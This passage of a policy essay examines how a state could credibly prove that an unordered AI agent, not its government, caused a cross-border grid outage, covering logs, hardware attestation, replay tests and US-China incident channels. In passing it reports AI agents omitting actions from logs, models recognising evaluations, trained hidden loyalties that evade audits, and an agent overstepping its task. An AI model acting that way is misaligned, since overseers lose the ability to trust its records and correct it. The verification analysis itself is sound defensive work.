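B also takes a legal risk if it strikes the wrong state. On a strict reading of the UN Charter, an honest mistake about an attack does not make the response lawful. In 1988, a US warship shot down an Iranian airliner that its crew had mistaken for an attacking aircraft. The United States then took a more lenient view of such mistakes, and several other governments seemed to agree. The international lawyer Marko Milanovic has tentatively suggested excusing a mistake if it was reasonable and the state had to decide immediately. A government that had days to ask questions could hardly claim that excuse.

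The law therefore gives B options other than revenge. If A is legally responsible, B can demand compensation, an apology and guarantees against a repetition, and it can put pressure on A through measures short of force. B can do this even if it is unsure whether A ordered the action. A guilty state would also gain less by falsely blaming its AI, because it would avoid retaliation but still owe compensation.

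Accepting responsibility can be a costly signal if A gives up some control over what happens next. Dumbaugh notes that American officials insisted on calling the $4.5 million for the embassy's victims "voluntary" to avoid admitting legal liability. A could instead accept liability for the outage on the first day, agree to let an international tribunal hear witnesses and demand documents, and promise to pay ten times the damage if the tribunal finds that A ordered the outage. A would pay for the damage if its denial was true, but would risk paying ten times as much and being exposed if it was lying.

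A's statement should accept the duty to repair the damage without endorsing what the agent did. Under Article 11 of the same articles, a state that acknowledges and adopts private conduct as its own becomes responsible for it. Iran did this when it endorsed the students who had seized the American embassy in Tehran in 1979.

Suppose that an innocent state accepts the tribunal's terms with probability 0.5 and a guilty one with probability 0.25. If A accepted, B's odds that A is guilty would fall from 6 to 1 to 3 to 1, a probability of 0.75, which is exactly B's threshold. If A also opened its records and the two decisions were independent, the odds would fall to 1 to 2, a probability of 0.33, and B would wait even if it feared a second blow. The true probability would be somewhat higher, because a guilty government that trusts its forged records enough to show them to B will also be more willing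 to show them to a tribunal.

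## Technical evidence that no one gave the order

A's government now needs evidence for its denial. B has no reason to trust A's records, and A is trying to show that something did not happen. Reinhold and Reuter (2023), in *Preventing the escalation of cyber conflicts*, looked for a way for a state to plausibly assure others that it had no part in a cyberattack. A's position is harder, because the attack did come from A.

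A cannot prove its innocence with any single document, although one genuine order would prove its guilt. Zhao (2026) derives a similar asymmetry formally in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*. If a firm claims that its agent always acts with permission, one authenticated exception refutes the claim, provided the list of permissions is complete. To support the claim, an auditor needs records that would have shown any exception and that neither the agent nor its operators wrote. Zhao also wants the parties to agree, before anyone looks at the evidence, on the exact claim, the records, who writes them and the rule for deciding.

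"Nobody in A ordered the outage" is too broad to check in this way, but A can break it into narrower claims:

| Part of the claim | Evidence that bears on it | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Which model ran | Signed reports from the chips, exact replay | Whether A ran another system elsewhere |
| What instructions it received | Logs of messages and permissions | Orders given outside the logged system |
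| Who had access to it | Records of accounts and keys | Whether someone used another person's account |
| What it was trained to do | Training data, and proof that this data produced this model | What the developers meant the training to achieve |
| When its operators found out | Alerts and messages with timestamps from outside A | Whether someone knew earlier and wrote nothing down |

### Logs that reveal changes

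If somebody typed an order to the agent, the log should contain it. A *tamper-evident* log lets an outsider detect later changes. It uses a hash function, which turns any text into a short string, or hash. The same text always gives the same hash, a changed text almost certainly gives a different one, and nobody can feasibly work out an unknown text from its hash. In a *hash chain*, the computer calculates each entry's hash from the entry and the previous entry's hash.

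Suppose the log's entries are the numbers 12, 45 and 30, and each hash is the last two digits of the sum of the entry and three times the previous hash. The hashes are then 12, 81 and 73. If someone later changes the first entry to 13, the hashes become 13, 84 and 82, so anyone who wrote down the 73 can tell that the log has changed. A forger could easily find other entries whose final hash is 73 under this toy formula, but finding a match is practically impossible with SHA-256, a standard hash function.

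The chain is of little use if only A keeps the final hash. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for controlling what agents may do, uses such a chain and concedes that someone with enough access could rewrite all of it, which only a hash stored elsewhere would expose. So A would have to deposit its latest hash with someone it doesn't control, such as a neutral country or B itself. B couldn't learn the log's contents from the hash. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), which applies the idea to robots, points out that the time between deposits determines how much recent history could disappear unnoticed. If A deposits a hash once a day, B can't rule out that A rewrote the last few hours before the outage.

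The technique is mature. *NovaFabric* (2026) traces it to Haber and Stornetta's work on timestamps, and notes that Certificate Transparency, the system of public logs for websites' security certificates, already uses a related method across the internet.

But a log can be unaltered and still be false or incomplete. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied the programs that run AI agents and write their logs. In 28 runs, they made one of these programs omit a reply from the model or invent a sentence, and the program's hash chain passed the check every time. Careful reading didn't help much. In a separate test, the best of three AI examiners noticed 49% of altered records and wrongly suspected 5% of clean ones, while a panel of people noticed 37% of altered records.

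A second record worked far better. Dai and colleagues had a separate program record what passed between the agent's software and the model, and which processes the agent started. Comparing this record with the agent's own log exposed 64 of 66 alterations, with no false alarms on 84 clean records. It also showed that one widely used program, running as released, had left some of the model's actions out of its log in 19 of 28 runs. In a crisis, B could easily mistake such gaps for a cover-up. The tasks lasted at most seven minutes, so the method still needs testing on an intrusion that takes a day or more. None of the 16 agent frameworks Dai and colleagues examined keeps a second record.

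For B to trust the second record, whoever writes it must be independent of A's government as well as of the company. Dai and colleagues checked their own second record against copies held by the model's provider, and all 708 calls matched. But if the company in A built the model itself, it is both provider and operator. Even if they are separate firms, A's government could order both to change their files, so at least the hashes should be stored abroad.

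Permission logs could help A's cyber command show that it ordered a break-in but not an outage. Zhao gives the example of a firm that says a person approves every external email. The log for one email shows that someone clicked "confirm" in the chat window, but a separate server holds no permission for that recipient and attachment, so the firm's claim fails. A's cyber command could require a signed permission naming the exact target and action for every operation abroad. If the permissions covered entering B's grid but not cutting the power, they would support A's account. They would not rule out an order given by telephone, and Zhao accepts that no record can establish what a person intended.

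Even a complete log needs interpretation. Gruber and Hilgert (2026), in *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, examined the traces left by OpenClaw, a popular open-source AI assistant. Its transcripts often let an investigator follow an action back through the model's reasoning to a user's message. But OpenClaw doesn't save everything the model was given before it acted, and a model's written reasoning may not reflect what led to its decision. Gruber and Hilgert propose classing each action as directly instructed, derived from an ambiguous instruction, started by the agent itself, or indeterminate. If the company told its agent to attack a mock utility with the same name as B's real one, and the agent caused the outage by attacking the real one, that attack would be derived from an ambiguous instruction.

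### What the chips and identifiers can show

*Hardware attestation* lets an outsider check what software a chip is running. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip uses them to create a signing key. The chip computes a hash of each layer of software as it loads, and on request it signs a report listing the hashes. According to *Double Blind Evals* (2026), the outsider then checks that the signature leads back to the manufacturer, that the hashes match the expected software, and that the report includes a number the outsider has just supplied, so no one can present an old report as new. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) describes a version that also includes a hash of the input and output, which ties a particular answer to a particular program.

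With such reports, the company could show that a known model, given the instructions in the log, produced the commands that cut the power. It would not have to reveal the model's *weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model. The reports would cover only machines on which the company had switched attestation on before the outage, so they could not be used to show what other machines in A did. Anyone who obtained the chip's secrets or the manufacturer's keys could forge the reports. If the manufacturer is in A, B may suspect that A's government has the keys. If the manufacturer is in B, A may be unwilling to run its military systems on the chips.

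*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rates the readiness of 20 methods for governing AI systems in use. It estimates that running a model inside attested hardware is about two or three years from being widely available, and that certificates for each of the model's outputs are perhaps five to ten years away. Two of the four major vendors that Ansari studied already sign parts of a model's reasoning or its requests to use a tool. The paper rates 17 of the methods as inadequate against a state that runs its own AI systems, and the other three, including attestation and signed requests, as offering partial protection. B would face such a state if the agent belonged to A's government. These are one researcher's judgments, although a second rater checked seven of the readiness ratings and agreed exactly on five.

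An *agent identifier* is a credential that connects an agent's actions to the account or organisation running it. Zhao describes an unfinished September 2026 draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops technical standards for the internet. Under the draft, a server issues permissions to identified agents. The draft's minimum records include the action an agent requested but not details such as the recipient, so a log that met the minimum might show that the agent sent a command but not whose grid received it.

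An identifier could lead B within minutes to the company that operated the agent, and would reveal little else. But a thief could use a stolen credential, and if people and agents share an account, B couldn't tell from the identifier which of them acted. B couldn't infer much from a missing identifier either, because a state that ordered an attack would be unlikely to include one, and many innocent companies don't use them yet.

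### Repeating the act before inspectors

A could rerun the saved model on the saved inputs while B's inspectors check whether it produces the recorded outputs word for word. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) reports that such exact replay is already possible in many systems if the hardware, software and settings are the same. A match would be good evidence that A had not invented the agent's side of the transcript, but it would not show that the inputs were complete.

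The inspectors could also have the agent restart the task many times and count how often it attacks a real target. Anthropic did something similar on its own after its incidents. Such reruns can't recreate everything. Even when Gruber and Hilgert fixed every variable they could, OpenClaw sometimes answered a request for a reminder by scheduling a task and sometimes by editing a file. The inspectors also can't let the agent attack B's grid again, so they would need a realistic simulation, and B might not want to show A's engineers how its grid works.

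Rare behaviour is hard to reproduce. If an agent does something with probability r in each run, the probability that it never does it in n independent runs is (1 − r)^n. An agent that attacks a real grid in 1% of runs has a 37% chance of completing 100 reruns without an attack.

A covertly misaligned model may also recognise the test and behave well. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) calls this the "blind spot" of every behavioural test, and cites a case in which an outside evaluator declined to assess a model's alignment because the model seemed to know it was being evaluated. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) explains that asking a model later doesn't reveal whether it recognised the test while it was working. The presence of inspectors might make the problem worse, since the models trained in *Training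 Natural Schemers* (2026) were more likely to judge a situation to be a test when a cue indicated that someone was watching.

How much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour is less certain. *A Calibrated Instrument* cites research by Knecht and colleagues, who found that models' remarks about being tested had little effect on what they did. Recognising a test could even make an agent more likely to repeat the attack that caused the outage. Mythos 5 published its malicious package after persuading itself that it was in a simulation, so an agent that attacked B's grid for the same reason might readily do it again when inspectors test it.

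A failed rerun should therefore not change B's mind much. Suppose the agent repeats the act before inspectors with probability 0.3 if nobody ordered it and 0.1 if A did. A failure is then 0.9/0.7, or about 1.3, times as likely if A gave the order. If B had correctly put the odds of an order at 2 to 1 in the crisis, a failure raises them to about 2.6 to 1. That is a probability of 0.72, still below B's retaliation threshold of 0.75. A successful repetition is one third as likely if A gave the order, and lowers the probability to 0.40.

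A method from Hua and colleagues can partly correct for a model behaving differently in tests. They trained a model to do this, then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved in a test as it did with real users. Inspectors would need access to the model's internals to use this method on A's agent, and A has strong reasons to refuse.

### Intent that is in the training

A guilty state might not need to order the attack on the day. It could have trained the agent in advance to attack B's grid under certain conditions. The log would then contain only innocent instructions, and the model that ran would match the attested one.

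Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, tested whether auditors could find such training. They gave three sizes of an open model a hidden loyalty to a particular politician. Under certain conditions, the models encouraged users about 70% of the time to take extreme and harmful actions that favoured the politician. Under other conditions, they behaved like ordinary assistants. Auditors who could only prompt the models tried five standard techniques, and never found the loyalty unless they knew which politician it served. Even then, no technique succeeded in more than 17% of attempts. An automated auditing program also failed to distinguish the altered models from ordinary ones unless it was given the politician's identity.

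The loyalty was much easier to detect in the training data. Another AI model read samples of the data and picked out the harmful examples even when they made up only about 3% of it, though it became less accurate as that share fell. The models were small by 2026 standards, and the auditors couldn't examine their internal workings, so better access might help. But the experiment shows that clean instructions and a well-behaved model prove little by themselves. A would also have to open its training data to inspection and show that this data produced the model that caused the outage.

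Inspectors could check the second point by repeating parts of the training. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes such partial reruns, but lists detecting data and code designed to fool inspectors as an open research problem. Even genuine data could be hard to judge, because a cyber command would naturally train its agent on attacks against power grids. Those examples would look incriminating whether or not anyone meant the agent to attack B.

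Training of this kind would also undermine the rerun. If A had trained the model to attack a real grid when given a harmless-looking exercise, the act might recur before inspectors as often as it would with an innocent state's agent. In that case the likelihood ratio would be 1, and B would learn nothing even from a successful repetition.

### Showing evidence without giving away secrets

The weights may be among the company's most valuable possessions, and anyone who copies them has the model. A military agent's logs could expose other operations. They could also reveal the flaw the agent used to enter B's grid, along with other flaws that A's intelligence service still uses, and B could then fix or exploit them.

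Arms control inspectors have sometimes avoided this problem by using a measurement that reveals one fact and little else. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe how inspectors under the treaty on intermediate-range nuclear forces measured neutrons from the warheads to distinguish the banned SS-20 missile from the permitted SS-25, which looked identical from the outside. Fujimoto and Benz know of no comparable measurement that would reveal whether an AI system is likely to do harm. They also argue that if a state's military AI causes a disaster by mistake, the state may be unable to explain it convincingly.

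A *zero-knowledge proof* is the closest mathematical equivalent. It shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else, so the company could prove that a particular model produced the agent's commands from particular inputs while keeping the model and inputs secret. Ansari reports that researchers have done this for small models, but that proofs for the most advanced models would take far too much time and computing power for commercial use. Faster proofs wouldn't fully solve B's problem, because an order might be among the secret inputs. A could also try to prove that no input mentioned B's grid, but people can word an order in countless ways.

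Limited disclosure has the same weakness. With the right kind of hash chain, A could show B the entries about the outage and keep the others sealed. B could confirm that the visible entries belonged to the original log, but couldn't tell whether a sealed entry contained the order.

A neutral facility might let someone examine the sealed entries without B seeing them. Baker and colleagues propose *trusted clusters*, small groups of computers that both sides can physically secure. Cankaya and colleagues propose devices that hash all the data entering and leaving a data centre. B would receive only the hashes but could later challenge any record, and A would then have to produce the matching data inside a secure facility. Splitters in the fibre-optic cables would let each side observe the other's equipment, so neither would have to trust a chip its rival chose.

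This design is well suited to finding widespread cheating. If A had misreported 0.1% of its records, B would have a 96% chance (1 − 0.999^3,200) of finding at least one false record with 3,200 random challenges. But an order could be a single message, and if there were a million records, B would have only a 0.3% chance of checking that message with 3,200 challenges. B would do better to challenge everything the agent received before the outage. Cankaya and colleagues have not yet tested the full device, and the design works only if inspectors can ensure that no other cable or radio link leaves the building.

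Most of this work is about treaties on large AI projects. Baker and colleagues consider the use of thousands of advanced chips over several months, whereas the agent that cut the power might have needed only a few chips for a day. They describe six layers of verification. Three use technology: security features in the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure, for example, power use. They expect that states could evade these three until research has advanced considerably. The others are whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence, which need little new technology. Only these are likely to uncover a spoken order, but their success depends on how many people knew about the order and how loyal those people are.

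*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates on-site inspection of data centres as currently deployable. However, it cites a study that finds it is not yet feasible to carry out the most demanding audits, which combine short-notice visits with destructive testing and continuous monitoring. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that greater access can often make up for missing technology. A must therefore let inspectors see more when the technology can keep less confidential.

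A panel from a neutral country might be an acceptable compromise. Its members could read the logs and examine the model while working inside A, then tell B only their conclusions about each of the five narrower claims. A could still mislead them by withholding material. It could also restrict what they may investigate, as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face intrusion. B would need to know in advance which records the panel could demand and what the panel would report if A refused.

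### What A must prepare in advance

Some of this evidence is nearly worthless if A starts collecting it after the outage. A hash deposited the next morning shows only that the log hasn't changed since then, and A might have rewritten it overnight. Second records, attestation reports and signed permissions must also exist when the agent acts. The company would also have to deposit hashes of the model and its training data when training ends. Otherwise, A could later present a different model or a cleaner set of data.

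Inspections, interviews and reruns of the model can begin after the incident, but they also require preparation. A rerun requires the saved model, its settings and all the inputs it received. Inspectors need A's permission to enter and B's agreement to treat their findings as evidence. After bombing the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, the United States took almost six weeks to deliver its full explanation, whereas B may choose its response within hours.

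The easiest useful step is for companies and government agencies to deposit hashes of their agents' logs and models with a neutral country every few minutes. This requires no new technology and reveals almost nothing about their contents. A second record outside the operator's control should come next, because the operator's log may be incomplete, and the hashes can only show that it hasn't changed since they were deposited. Attestation can follow as the hardware improves.

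A state that planned its attack long in advance could still deposit a clean log and give the order in private. But it would have to arrange the deception before the attack and keep it consistent across records it could no longer change. A government that decided to attack in the middle of a crisis would find that difficult, so early deposits would be most informative about hasty orders.

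## Warning channels and agreements between rivals

A's evidence can prevent a strike only if people in B who can understand it receive it before B's leaders decide. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a line for warnings about AI incidents, but they have published almost nothing about how it will work.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI (Tsinghua CISS, *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*). By July the two governments were reportedly planning September talks, which Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) described as the first on AI under the Trump administration. Shortly before Xi's state visit to Washington, economic officials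 met in New York and discussed sharing information about AI risks and giving each other early warnings, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*.

When the visit ended on 25 September, the US government announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", named after Trump's preferred term for AI, and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The next exchange in the dialogue is due by November. The Chinese State Council's version, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes, is nearly identical but uses "AI" throughout. If American officials took "super intelligence" to mean only the most advanced models, they might see no need to report an accident with an ordinary one. ABC News' *China and the US agree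 to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the two countries also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces.

On 10 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the coming summit in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue and that he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that neither government had explained who would staff the channel, which incidents would qualify or what should happen after a warning. Bessent wanted warnings to be swift, which does not specify a deadline.

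Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said afterwards that they favoured "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition" (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). Bessent said the leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither statement settled how the incident channel would work. It is also unclear whether the separate dialogue due that month took place. On 24 November, a caption in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (roughly, "What should the US-China AI dialogue discuss next?", 2026) still listed it as planned for November.

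The understanding on military decisions could make a false signal more convincing. Suppose A has promised that a human will approve every major military action, and then an AI agent in A's cyber command cuts B's power without orders. The promise gives B one more reason to believe a human approved the attack.

### The record of existing lines

The United States and China already have a hotline between their capitals and a Defense Telephone Link between their armed forces. Karson and Koh, in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, explain why neither suits an AI emergency. A call on the defence link requires 48 hours' notice, and the people at either end lack the expertise to judge what an AI system has done. Both lines have also failed during political disputes. Calls on the hotline went unanswered after the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and after an American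 surveillance aircraft collided with a Chinese fighter near Hainan in 2001. China left the defence link unused when Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House, visited Taiwan in 2022, and during the balloon incident of 2023.

The balloon is the closest of these cases to an act that nobody ordered. In early 2023 it drifted across the United States, and American officials called it a spying device. China said it was a civilian airship that the wind had blown off course. After an American fighter shot it down, the US defence secretary asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, who refused. President Biden later said that Xi had been embarrassed because he hadn't known where the balloon was. If that is right, China's refusal to talk was poor evidence of what Xi had intended. Officials may not answer a call because nobody has yet told them what happened or what they may say.

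Hotlines have worked better when a government was explaining actions its rival could see. On 8 June 1967, during the Six-Day War, Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the Liberty, off the Egyptian coast. President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that American aircraft were flying to the ship to investigate. Soviet forces in the Mediterranean could check this by watching where the aircraft went. B can similarly check a message about which machines the agent entered, but not one about A's intentions.

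### A narrow civilian channel

Karson and Koh, who work at a think tank called the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, made their proposal between the May and September summits. They want both governments to join a channel voluntarily, with no enforceable commitments, and use it only to share technical facts about incidents. They would place it in civilian agencies because political disputes seem especially likely to disrupt military contacts. The State Department could run the American side with help from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's main contact with the leading AI companies. China's foreign ministry could run the Chinese side with help from the Cyberspace Administration, which regulates AI.

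They define an incident as a distinct event in which an AI system's malfunction, misuse or unexpected behaviour endangers life or property and requires an urgent, large-scale response. The outage in B would qualify. The Hugging Face intrusion probably wouldn't, although outsiders learned more from it about acts nobody ordered than from almost any other case.

The proposal would set three tiers for when and how the two governments use the channel. It is a preview of a longer report and doesn't define the tiers, but it borrows from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that distinguishes between sharing information, reporting an incident and responding to one. The tiers might therefore range from routine exchanges, to a warning about a particular event, to joint work on an ongoing emergency.

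Xiao Qian's idea of emergency contact points would be simpler to set up. Each government would name in advance the people the other should call. The United States and Russia made a similar arrangement for cyber incidents in 2013, using the centres through which they already exchanged notices about nuclear weapons. In October 2016 the Obama administration used that channel to warn Moscow about interference in the American presidential election. Since 2024 the United Nations has also kept a directory of national contacts for serious cyber incidents. But a contact would be of little help in an AI incident if they couldn't read the agent's logs or had no authority to ask a company for them.

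Karson and Koh want regular exchanges between emergencies to keep the channel working. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, likewise want Washington and Beijing to develop a habit of talking. Regular exchanges could also make B's estimate more accurate. If A and other states had reported minor accidents for a year before the crisis, B's analysts might have known how often AI agents now conceal their actions, and put the probability that A ordered the attack at 0.67 instead of 0.86. B would then wait unless it feared a second attack.

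### Leaving out the question of blame

Karson and Koh exclude attribution from the channel and would handle "clearly adversarial, state-attributed incidents" elsewhere. The restriction makes sense because neither government is likely to admit a failure on a line the other uses to gather material for accusations. But after the outage, B's leaders will first want to know whether A's government caused it. If they decide it did, the outage no longer belongs in the channel, and B may stop using the channel just when A has something useful to say. It would be safer to keep every incident in the channel until the technical work is done, even after B has made a formal accusation, and let the two leaders argue about blame on another line.

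A can help prevent a strike without discussing blame. It can tell B which systems the agent entered, which passwords it took and how to shut it out. B can check and use these facts without trusting A, as long as it doesn't run any software that A sends. If the message enables B to shut the agent out, and B no longer fears a second attack, its threshold for striking rises from 0.50 back to 0.75. With the correct estimate of 0.67 for the probability that A is guilty, B now waits, even if the message hasn't changed that estimate.

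To keep B from striking, the message has to remove most of B's fear of a second attack. If B still values preventing that attack at 1, instead of 2, the threshold is 3 ÷ (2 + 3), or 0.60, and B strikes. B waits only if that value falls below 0.5, a quarter of the original. If B is still using its outdated estimate of 0.86, it strikes even with no fear of a second attack.

A guilty state would also lose more than an innocent one by sending such a list, because it would give up access it had worked to gain. The list should therefore make B somewhat less suspicious, though A might leave out the routes it most wants to keep.

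None of this is possible until A knows the agent exists, so the channel must let B make the first report. B could send the time of the intrusion, the network addresses and the stolen credentials, and ask A to have its companies search their records. This would reveal part of what B knew, and a guilty A could use it to prepare a better cover story. To limit this risk, B could hold back a few details and check whether A's reply included them, which would at least show whether A was sharing what it found.

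A might first reply only that it has received the report, that its companies are searching, and that it will write again at a stated hour. A guilty state could send the same reply, so it isn't evidence of A's innocence. But it gives B's leaders a time to wait for, and a reason to become more suspicious if A misses it.

How soon A can say more depends on how quickly its companies report incidents. Since January 2026, a California law has required large AI developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Fifteen days is far too long in a crisis, and the deadline is counted only from when the company discovers the incident. Karson and Koh acknowledge that reporting inside both countries is underdeveloped, but they would start work on the channel anyway because negotiating one also takes time.

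A civilian channel would also be of little use if the agent belonged to A's cyber command. Officials who test commercial models wouldn't know what the agent had been doing, and the military might not tell them. In that case, the planned memorandum between the American and Chinese armed forces may matter more than the AI channel.

### Rules for ships and machines

States have also tried to reduce dangerous misunderstandings by agreeing in advance how their forces will behave. In the 1960s American and Soviet warships often harassed each other by steering close or pointing guns. In May 1967 the American destroyer Walker collided with Soviet warships in the Sea of Japan on two successive days. Five years later the two governments signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement. It required captains to keep clear of the other side's formations and signal their manoeuvres, and it forbade them to simulate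 attacks by aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes. The navies exchanged information about collisions through their attachés and met every year to review complaints.

Dangerous encounters became much rarer after the agreement, even though it didn't limit either fleet. But it couldn't stop deliberate acts. In 1988 Soviet ships bumped two American warships in the Black Sea in a dispute about the right to sail through Soviet waters.

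In *AI and International Stability* (2021), Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed a similar agreement for autonomous military systems, especially at sea and in the air. They hoped shared rules would reduce accidental escalation and make it clearer how far people had intended a machine's actions. The idea suits a drone that reliably follows its programming. If both sides know that one state's drones turn away at a certain distance, the other's captains have less reason to fire on a drone that approaches.

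An agreement like the 1972 naval one suits a misaligned agent less well. The naval rules worked because captains generally obeyed their admirals, so a gun aimed at a ship became a clearer sign of hostility after 1972. A misaligned agent may break a rule that its own government wants it to follow, much as Mythos 5 sometimes went ahead despite a reminder to stay within its task. If B interpreted the broken rule like an aimed gun, the agreement would make B more confident in its mistaken belief that the other government was hostile.

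An agreement about AI agents would therefore be more useful if its main duties fell on the governments and companies that run them. For example, they could promise to maintain a way to stop an agent quickly and to search their records within a fixed number of hours of a rival's request. B could see whether A answered on time. The agreement would have to cover companies because one limited to military drones would not apply to the agent in B's power grid.

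The American and Soviet navies kept up their contacts through most of the later Cold War disputes. The United States and China have held maritime consultations since 1998, but China cancelled them in 2022 after Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. Karson and Koh's preference for civilian hosts reflects this record with China rather than a general rule that militaries are worse at maintaining contact.

### When to raise the alarm

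In a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article summarised by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche warns that the United States and China have no shared criteria for when an incident warrants notifying the other. He thinks one side could therefore mistake a technical event for an attack.

In *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What will the US and China discuss in November's AI dialogue?"), Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, said the two countries should first define what counts as a major risk and a severe loss of control, then decide which incidents to report, how quickly and with what information. The article was not an official agenda, though the account said it had spoken to someone involved in the Chinese negotiations. The account also wanted consequences for failing to report, whereas Karson and Koh want the channel to be voluntary.

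If reporting is voluntary, B can learn very little from A's silence. If it is compulsory, a state that hides an attack also breaks an agreement, which may deter it slightly. But a government that doesn't know about its company's agent will be silent too, so the reporting deadline can fairly start only when that government finds out. B would then need evidence of when A's government found out, such as alerts with timestamps from outside A.

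Public health has a tested way to set the threshold for notification. Under the World Health Organization's International Health Regulations, a government assesses whether an outbreak has serious effects, is unusual or unexpected, could spread to other countries, and could lead to restrictions on travel or trade. If at least two of these are true, the government must notify the organisation within 24 hours of its assessment. A similar test for AI might replace the last criterion with whether another state could take the event for an attack.

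The outage would meet all four conditions. The takeover of the German wiki by OpenAI's agents would probably meet two, because it was unexpected and crossed a border. It caused no emergency, so it falls outside Karson and Koh's definition. A low threshold would capture many minor cases like this one, and B's analysts would learn from those reports how agents misbehave. Governments could send them in monthly batches and reserve immediate alerts for dangerous incidents.

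Karson and Koh would treat accidents and attacks differently, and so would the players in RAND's 2025 exercise. The distinction is sensible once the facts are known, but on the first evening nobody knows whether the outage was an accident or an attack, and a state that did attack will naturally call it an accident.

An American-Soviet agreement of 1971 on the risk of nuclear war required each side to notify the other immediately, without first establishing the cause, of an accidental, unauthorised "or any other unexplained incident" involving a possible nuclear detonation that could create a risk of war. Each side also had to notify the other if its missile warning systems detected unidentified objects or signs of interference that could create such a risk. An AI agreement could likewise start by treating every serious incident as unexplained. The originating state would have to stop the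 agent, preserve the records and send the technical facts. A state that falsely claimed an accident would have to take the same steps as an honest one, and refusing would count against it.

### Deception and exposed weaknesses

A government can also use a warning channel to lie. In the autumn of 1962 Georgi Bolshakov, a Soviet intelligence officer whom the Kennedys used as a private channel to Khrushchev, assured Robert Kennedy that the Soviet Union was sending Cuba only defensive weapons. Soviet nuclear missiles were already on the island. Bolshakov probably didn't know this, which suggests that even a trusted official who is sincere can pass on his government's lies. B should therefore give most weight to facts it can check, even if its experts know A's experts well.

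Regular reporting creates another opening for deception. A state planning an attack could spend a year reporting invented accidents, so that its rival came to believe that acts no one had ordered were common. The rival could guard against this by asking for technical details of each accident and checking some of the reports with the supposed victims.

Distrust may also keep the channel from becoming useful. Kyle Chan of Brookings, cited by EconoTimes, suggests starting with limited exchanges of nonsensitive technical information. Karson and Koh mention an American worry that China might demand concessions for taking part. They think this is less likely if both governments feel about equally threatened by AI incidents, and they see some signs that this is starting to happen.

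An honest warning can also reveal its sender's weaknesses. If A tells B that an agent has escaped, B learns that A cannot control one of its systems, and perhaps which flaw the agent used. B's report would show A how badly the grid was damaged and how well B can trace an intruder. During a standoff, each might reasonably worry that the other would exploit this information. A's officials would be tempted to tell no one until the company had stopped the agent, and in the meantime B would have to interpret the outage without the information A had.
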